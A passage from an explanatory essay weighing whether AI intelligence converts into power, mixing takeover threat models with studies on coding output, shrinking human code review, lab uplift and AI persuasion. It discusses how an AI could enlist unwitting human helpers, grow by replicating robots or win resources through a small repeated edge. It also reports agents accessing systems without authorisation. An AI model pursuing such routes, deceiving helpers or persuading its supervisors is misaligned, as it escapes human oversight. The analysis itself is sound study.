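A fairly small change in ρ makes the difference between a doubling and a thousandfold increase. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well computing power and researchers can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In a simple version of their model, the two looked like substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, the two looked like complements, meaning that a shortage of one holds back the other. The data are too limited to settle which result is right.

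Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argued in the same year that a shortage of computing power probably wouldn't stop AI research from accelerating at first. Better algorithms let researchers run the same experiment with less computing power, so more thinking can partly make up for the shortage.

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti are more cautious about the economy as a whole. In their model, tasks still done by people hold back the automated ones, and by 2060 output is only about a fifth higher than without the acceleration. Nobody has yet observed research or an economy with almost unlimited thinking and a fixed supply of everything else, so both sides are extrapolating from a world in which thinking was scarce.

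### Permission

People can refuse to provide the other inputs that power requires. Grace notes that a person's power varies enormously with whether they have a job, get paid, are listened to, hold citizenship or serve as president. If an AI's earnings go to its owners and it can't own property or vote, it has fewer ways to build up power gradually.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that talk of intelligence conflates capability with power. Capability is what a system can do when somebody sets it a task, and power is the ability to change the world around it. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they say that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning, and that separating capability from power rebuts the idea that human labour will become superfluous.

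The argument that power comes from tools rather than brains is based mainly on human history. People's brains have hardly changed over the last several thousand years, so its proponents attribute the growth of human power in that time to tools. On this view, AI is another tool that makes people more able, so human ability is not a fixed level for machines to overtake. And if power does come from tools, people can decide how much of it to give a machine.

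Operators decide how much access to give an AI system when they deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. They can follow the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that each program should get only the access its job requires. An AI that books flights, for example, would get an airline account and a spending limit, but no access to the payroll. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI this way even if it doesn't share their values, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

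They also expect to have time to get it right. In Narayanan's account, a new method first has to become a product. Individuals then have to learn to use it, and organisations, laws and customs have to adapt. There is a limit to how fast each stage can happen. Factory owners, for example, got little benefit from electricity until they reorganised their factories. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, yet it employs 55% more radiologists than it did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists.

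Alexander and his colleagues reject this view. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself repeatedly within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will make irrelevant any calculation about what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the important limits are outside the AI system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

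Some limits outside an AI system hold however capable it is. A better-designed AI still needs electricity, and it can't make patients in a clinical trial age faster. Other outside limits are people's refusals and the software that enforces them. A more capable system may be better at changing people's minds and finding flaws in software, so these limits may hold less well against it.

The history of tools is also less reassuring than Narayanan and Kapoor make it sound. Humans made their own tools from materials they found, so apes had no chance to withhold them. An AI that can program can similarly make its own software tools. Withholding tools is most likely to work for physical ones, which are harder for an AI to make.

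Withholding access from an AI also makes it less useful. An AI that asks before every payment is safer than one that doesn't, but a company whose competitors have dropped this rule will be tempted to drop it too. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of even a chief executive like Tim Cook. If it does, the people formally in control may understand very little of what they approve.

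Other critics object mainly to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of reasoning that AI must be continuous with past technologies, and therefore normal, because its effects arrive gradually. But the effects may be gradual only at first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also argues in *Import AI 458* that AI can't be treated as a normal technology if it advances as far as he expects (Clark 2026).

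Narayanan and Kapoor claim less than these critics suppose. The journalist Derek Thompson points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that they compare AI to electricity, the car and the internet, and never said it was unimportant. They also accept that parts of their framework may eventually need revising, and they don't describe what comes after the advanced AI they have in mind. This makes their position easier to defend, but a superintelligence might come in that later period.

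Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that forecasters treat highly capable AI as an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent, which will simply dissolve human institutions. Many forecasts deserve this criticism. However, an institution can survive and still come under someone else's control. In 1765 the East India Company got the Mughal emperor to sign over the revenues of Bengal, and it went on governing in his name.

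### Opponents with AI of their own

A machine trying to take control would face people who also had powerful AI. Grace therefore thinks "human level" rises as people get better tools. An AI system that made art in 2022 would have been far faster than a 2015 artist, but perhaps not much faster than a 2022 artist with the new tools.

She thinks an AI agent has some advantages over a person with an AI tool. There may be no tool that does what the agent can do. An agent can also take its final goal into account at every step, whereas a tool handles one part of the job without information about the overall purpose. And an agent doesn't have to stop to pick up a tool. She thinks this last advantage matters most for quick, unimportant tasks. Someone good at mental arithmetic may spend less on groceries, but anyone buying a house can take the time to find a calculator.

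On this view, the gap would be small in slow, important matters such as advanced science, and large in fast-moving ones. That is only partly reassuring, because some of the contests that matter most for power move very fast. When a network is under attack, for example, a human may not have time to consult anything.

A reader commenting on Grace's essay added that if AI is better than people, a team of two AIs should beat a team of one AI and one person. Chess supports this, because chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. Human partners mattered more in 2005, when two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. But even now, a person with an equally good program can still compete by playing whatever move it suggests.

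People might therefore keep pace with a superintelligence by relying on other AI systems. This would work only if those systems were nearly as capable as the superintelligence and kept working for the people who rely on them. If one project is far ahead, as Bostrom thinks possible, the first condition fails.

### Ways round the limits

Copying an AI gives it more labour, but each copy needs chips and electricity, so access to machines limits the number of copies. Grace believes the total amount of thinking matters more than how clever any one system is. She says AI systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems that together were as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

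An AI could use people to do its physical work without telling them its purpose, as in Yudkowsky's story of the mail-order proteins. Most of the workers who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge for the Manhattan Project didn't know what they were making until the United States bombed Hiroshima, so secrecy is possible even on a vast scale. But those workers trusted their employer, and the government could requisition land and keep out inspectors. An AI using human helpers would need either a much smaller project or a very convincing cover story.

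Simulation can replace some experiments. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing millions of games against itself. This was possible because a computer needs only the rules of chess to simulate the game perfectly. The physical world is harder to simulate accurately. The United States has not set off a nuclear test explosion since 1992 and relies largely on computer models to check its weapons, but it built and checked those models with data from more than a thousand earlier tests. Simulation therefore saves the least time on new subjects, where people have done few experiments.

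Robots could eventually free an AI from depending on people. The main limit would then be how fast the robots multiplied. Suppose there were a thousand robots that could do any factory work, including building more robots. If their number doubled every year, they would reach a billion in 20 years. If it doubled every three months, they would get there in five. People would presumably notice in either case, though they might welcome the robots for their work.

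The AI might also need only a small advantage if it competes many times. If it has a 55% chance of winning each round of a contest, it has about an 84% chance of winning a majority of 101 independent rounds, and a 99.9% chance of winning a majority of 1,001. Casinos make money from a small edge in the same way.

A similar calculation addresses Grace's doubt that an advantage in intelligence would outweigh a disadvantage in everything else. In it, an AI starts with 10 units of resources and its opponents with 990, and they bet one unit per round until one side has everything.

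| Chance that the AI wins each round | Chance that it ends up with everything |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 55% | 87% |

If the AI has no edge, its chance of winning depends entirely on its starting share of the resources, but a small edge is usually enough to overcome a 99-to-1 disadvantage. Starting resources still matter because the AI's main danger is losing everything in the early rounds. If it begins with only one unit out of 1,000, its chance of winning falls to 18%.

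However, the AI needs about 10,000 rounds to win everything this way, and the calculation assumes that its opponents keep betting one unit at a time. Casinos throw out customers who win too consistently. People who saw an AI steadily gaining on them could refuse to play, or pool their resources and bet far more than it could match while its holdings were still small.

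## What AI systems have shown so far

Researchers can now check these arguments against real AI systems, whose measured ability has risen quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, described in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each system's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts. METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure the best systems, and estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Lower estimates are rough too. Switching to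 a new set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 by 55%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting errors in the expert times might cut the best systems' horizons by about 30%, but doesn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

We can't use Epoch's index or IQ scores to calculate the percentage gain in power from a 1% gain in intelligence. The closest substitute is several studies that measure both how much AI adds at one step of a job and how much the job's final output increases.

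### From writing code to releasing software

The largest of these studies, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), covers programming, where people adopted AI early. It uses data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers who share code on GitHub. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

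| Stage | Output after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so the elasticity of releases with respect to commits is about 0.25. The elasticity with respect to lines of code is 0.09, but that figure is misleadingly low because AI tools tend to write verbose code.

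Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-input formula like the one for computing power and researchers. At each stage, people have to combine the work arriving from the stage before, *U*, with their own effort, *H*. The values that best fit the autocomplete data give:

output = (0.75*U*^−3 + 0.25*H*^−3)^(−1/3)

If *H* stays at 1 and *U* grows without limit, output can't exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.6. A line of code goes through five such stages before release, and the gain shrinks at each one. In this model, a tool that wrote unlimited code but helped with nothing else would raise releases by about 9%. Autocomplete roughly tripled the lines of code and raised releases by 10%, so it had already reached that limit.

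The ceiling limits a tool much less if the tool also helps at later stages. Agents that work alone can produce a whole pull request, and they increased the number of pull requests by far more than the model predicted from their effect on code. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the human bottleneck is moving to stages closer to the finished product. If AI eventually did every stage, including review, this particular limit would disappear.

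Producing more apps does not necessarily attract more users. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than earlier months' apps had, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. People also have limited time to spend on their phones, so developers who all have the same tools may be competing harder for the same attention.

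In the study, developers released somewhat more software, but its total audience did not grow. This suggests that nobody gained much power from the extra code. The companies that sell the AI tools collected their fees whether or not anyone used the apps. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and the developers chose for themselves whether to adopt AI.

### A company that doubled its output

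A single company can reorganise its work around AI more easily than a whole industry can. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026.

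The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. AI was responsible for only part of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with others in the same month, they estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average multipliers of only 1.14 and 1.18, and neither was statistically clear. However, these methods may understate a gain that grows as people use AI more.

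The gain was also expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856, about twenty times as much, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The size of the gain depended on the age of the codebase. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could have been due to chance.

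The company ran short of people to check the code. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so it let AI do much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a person wrote any comment fell from 39% to 21%. The company didn't have to undo changes more often than before, but He and colleagues couldn't measure hidden defects or how much the extra code was worth. They also regard the company as close to a best case, since it didn't limit its engineers' use of AI.

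Most of the benefit presumably went to the company, which owns the code, but its engineers lost some of their control over what went into the product. The company handed this control to AI systems because people couldn't read the code fast enough, not because any system seized it or talked anyone into giving it up. To take it back, the company would have to slow down or hire a lot of reviewers. So people may give AI systems considerable authority long before the systems are clever enough to take it.

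Something similar may be happening elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. Weighting the figures by contributor removes that gap. But among developers classed as operating fleets of agents, the share of changes reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

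It is less clear which users gain most. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* reports that, among about 160,000 developers, beginners used AI more but experienced programmers got nearly all the productivity gains. A study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers. The first study measured AI use through 2024, before better agents appeared, so newer tools may have narrowed the gap.

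### Company profits

Large companies are scaling up their use of AI agents, but survey respondents are no more likely than a year earlier to say that AI has affected earnings. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Only 37% of respondents said AI had affected earnings at all, the same share as the year before, according to ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises*.

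This result is poor evidence that AI does little for profits. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports 1,719 responses from 97 countries, so the sample is broad. But the survey collected people's impressions rather than company accounts, and it counted a tiny effect on earnings the same as a huge one, so the effects could have doubled at the same 37% of firms without changing the result.

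Competition could also hide a real gain in capability. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut its costs by a tenth, they may all have to lower their prices, and their customers will get most of the benefit. The firms would then be more capable without gaining power over one another.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, help people with physical work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters off. They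 didn't tell participants which methods or materials to use.

These models had outperformed experts on written biology tests. Yet only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

AI did seem to help people get part of the way. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% in the group without it, and they took about six days less on average. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it. So few people finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core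 tasks, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

The models often got genetic sequences and materials wrong, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it than after reading an explanation, as with the Inuit bow.

AI added little power in this trial, and any it did add went to the user. The models are now more than a year old, so the result is a poor guide to what today's systems would do for the same people. It is much better evidence that a model can score high on a written test and still have very little practical effect.

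### Persuasion and donations

The results for persuasion have been very different. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

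AI moved people's opinions 8.2 points further than members of the public did. It beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, professional fundraisers by 5.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them, and they could win up to £1,000. After they spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, they were still 4.1 points behind.

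The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it sent nearly 300 words in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage was therefore closer to what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence than to an ability to make better arguments. The fast version made about three times as many factual claims as the slow one and had about 1.4 times the persuasive effect. Participants were bad at spotting false claims, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones.

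In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

This counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The evidence is indirect, because giving away a few pence of a bonus does people little harm. The conversations were also written exchanges between strangers, and the participants had volunteered for paid research. Canvassers might be more persuasive face to face, and friends might be more persuasive still.

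Most of the effect didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. In the charity experiment, they found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months. This kind of lead is therefore most useful when one decision settles the matter, such as a vote or a payment, or when the AI can keep talking to the same people.

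The AI system gained nothing for itself in these experiments, because the researchers chose its goals and the charity got the money. In ordinary use, the power would go first to whoever had the best system, such as a political campaign with more money than its rivals. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides had equally good systems, the power could go instead to the developer, which can decide what positions its AI will argue for. A system with its own aims could use the same skill on the people supervising it, but these experiments don't show whether any system has such aims.

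### Networks, revenue and unauthorised access

AI has also improved quickly at hacking, another of Bostrom's superpowers. The UK government's AI Security Institute has AI systems attack simulated computer networks, and newer systems get further than older ones. These simulations are a good test of whether a system can find its way through a network, but a weaker test of power, because a real network may have staff who notice an intruder, disconnect machines and change the passwords. The power would also depend on who was using the system, since defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws.

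AI developers' revenue has grown much faster than that of most companies. Their systems' abilities have clearly brought these developers power, because money buys computers, staff and political influence. But developers have to spend a great deal of this revenue on computing. The money also belongs to the companies and their investors, not to the AI systems that generate it.

In 2026, AI agents also accessed external computer systems without authorisation, so operators can't assume that the limits they set will hold. But these incidents don't show that an AI could keep control of a system once the owner noticed and tried to remove the AI.

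### Why some kinds of work respond faster

The cases differ in whether the work is digital, how soon a mistake becomes obvious, and who else has to cooperate.

| Work | Where it happens | How soon mistakes show | Who else has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | On a computer | Often within seconds | Hardly anyone |
| Getting people to use an app | On a computer | Weeks or months | Reviewers, app stores and users |
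| Changing an opinion by text | On a computer | By the next reply | One person willing to talk |
| Raising a company's profits | Everywhere | Months or years | Managers, staff and customers |
| Growing cells | In a laboratory | Days | Whoever supplies the equipment |

Quick feedback makes unreliable AI systems useful. An AI with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If it can tell when it has succeeded, it can do this in ten minutes when each attempt takes a minute, but it needs ten weeks when each takes a week in a laboratory, and the materials may run out first. Developers can also train AI more easily on tasks that a computer can check, so ability tends to rise fastest on these tasks.

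It isn't enough for work to be digital, though. Apps are built and distributed digitally, yet their total use didn't rise. As Amdahl's law predicts, the gain was limited by the part AI didn't speed up, which was human attention. The persuasion research avoided this bottleneck by paying people for their attention. An AI trying to persuade the public would first have to get people to open the message.

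Restricted access slows AI down in most kinds of work. A novice can't grow cells without a laboratory, even with AI's help, and an agent can't reorganise a company if its managers refuse. But in hacking, getting past restrictions is the task. Hacking is also digital and often gives quick feedback, so it has almost everything that helps AI turn ability into results. If greater intelligence soon brings an AI system power that nobody chose to give it, computer networks are a likely place for that to happen.

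### What present systems can tell us about superintelligence

Today's AI systems are far better than people at some things and worse at others, so their failures are weak evidence about a mind that is better at nearly everything. If a project has ten steps that all have to work, and an AI has a 99% chance of completing each of nine steps but only a 50% chance of completing the tenth, it will finish the project about 46% of the time. If the tenth step also becomes 99% reliable, that rises to 90%. Someone who watched the system improve at only the other nine steps would have seen its test scores rise while its results barely changed, and might have wrongly concluded that ability didn't matter.

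The number of software releases may be modest and the laboratory results disappointing because people still do the slow parts of software development and laboratory work. In that case, a system that could do those parts well might have a much larger effect. Or the remaining steps might be slow for everyone, however intelligent, because cells take days to grow and customers take months to change their habits. The results so far fit both explanations.

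The successes are just as hard to extrapolate from. In the persuasion experiments, people set up the conversations, found the participants and told the AI what to argue for. A superintelligence trying to gain power would have to do all of this without their help, possibly while people tried to stop it. None of these systems had one of Bostrom's cognitive superpowers, either. Being more persuasive than a champion debater in a text conversation falls far short of surpassing the rest of civilisation, which includes people who use AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep debaters from getting help from a chatbot, which made for a fair comparison between people and machines, but the debaters could have used one outside the laboratory.
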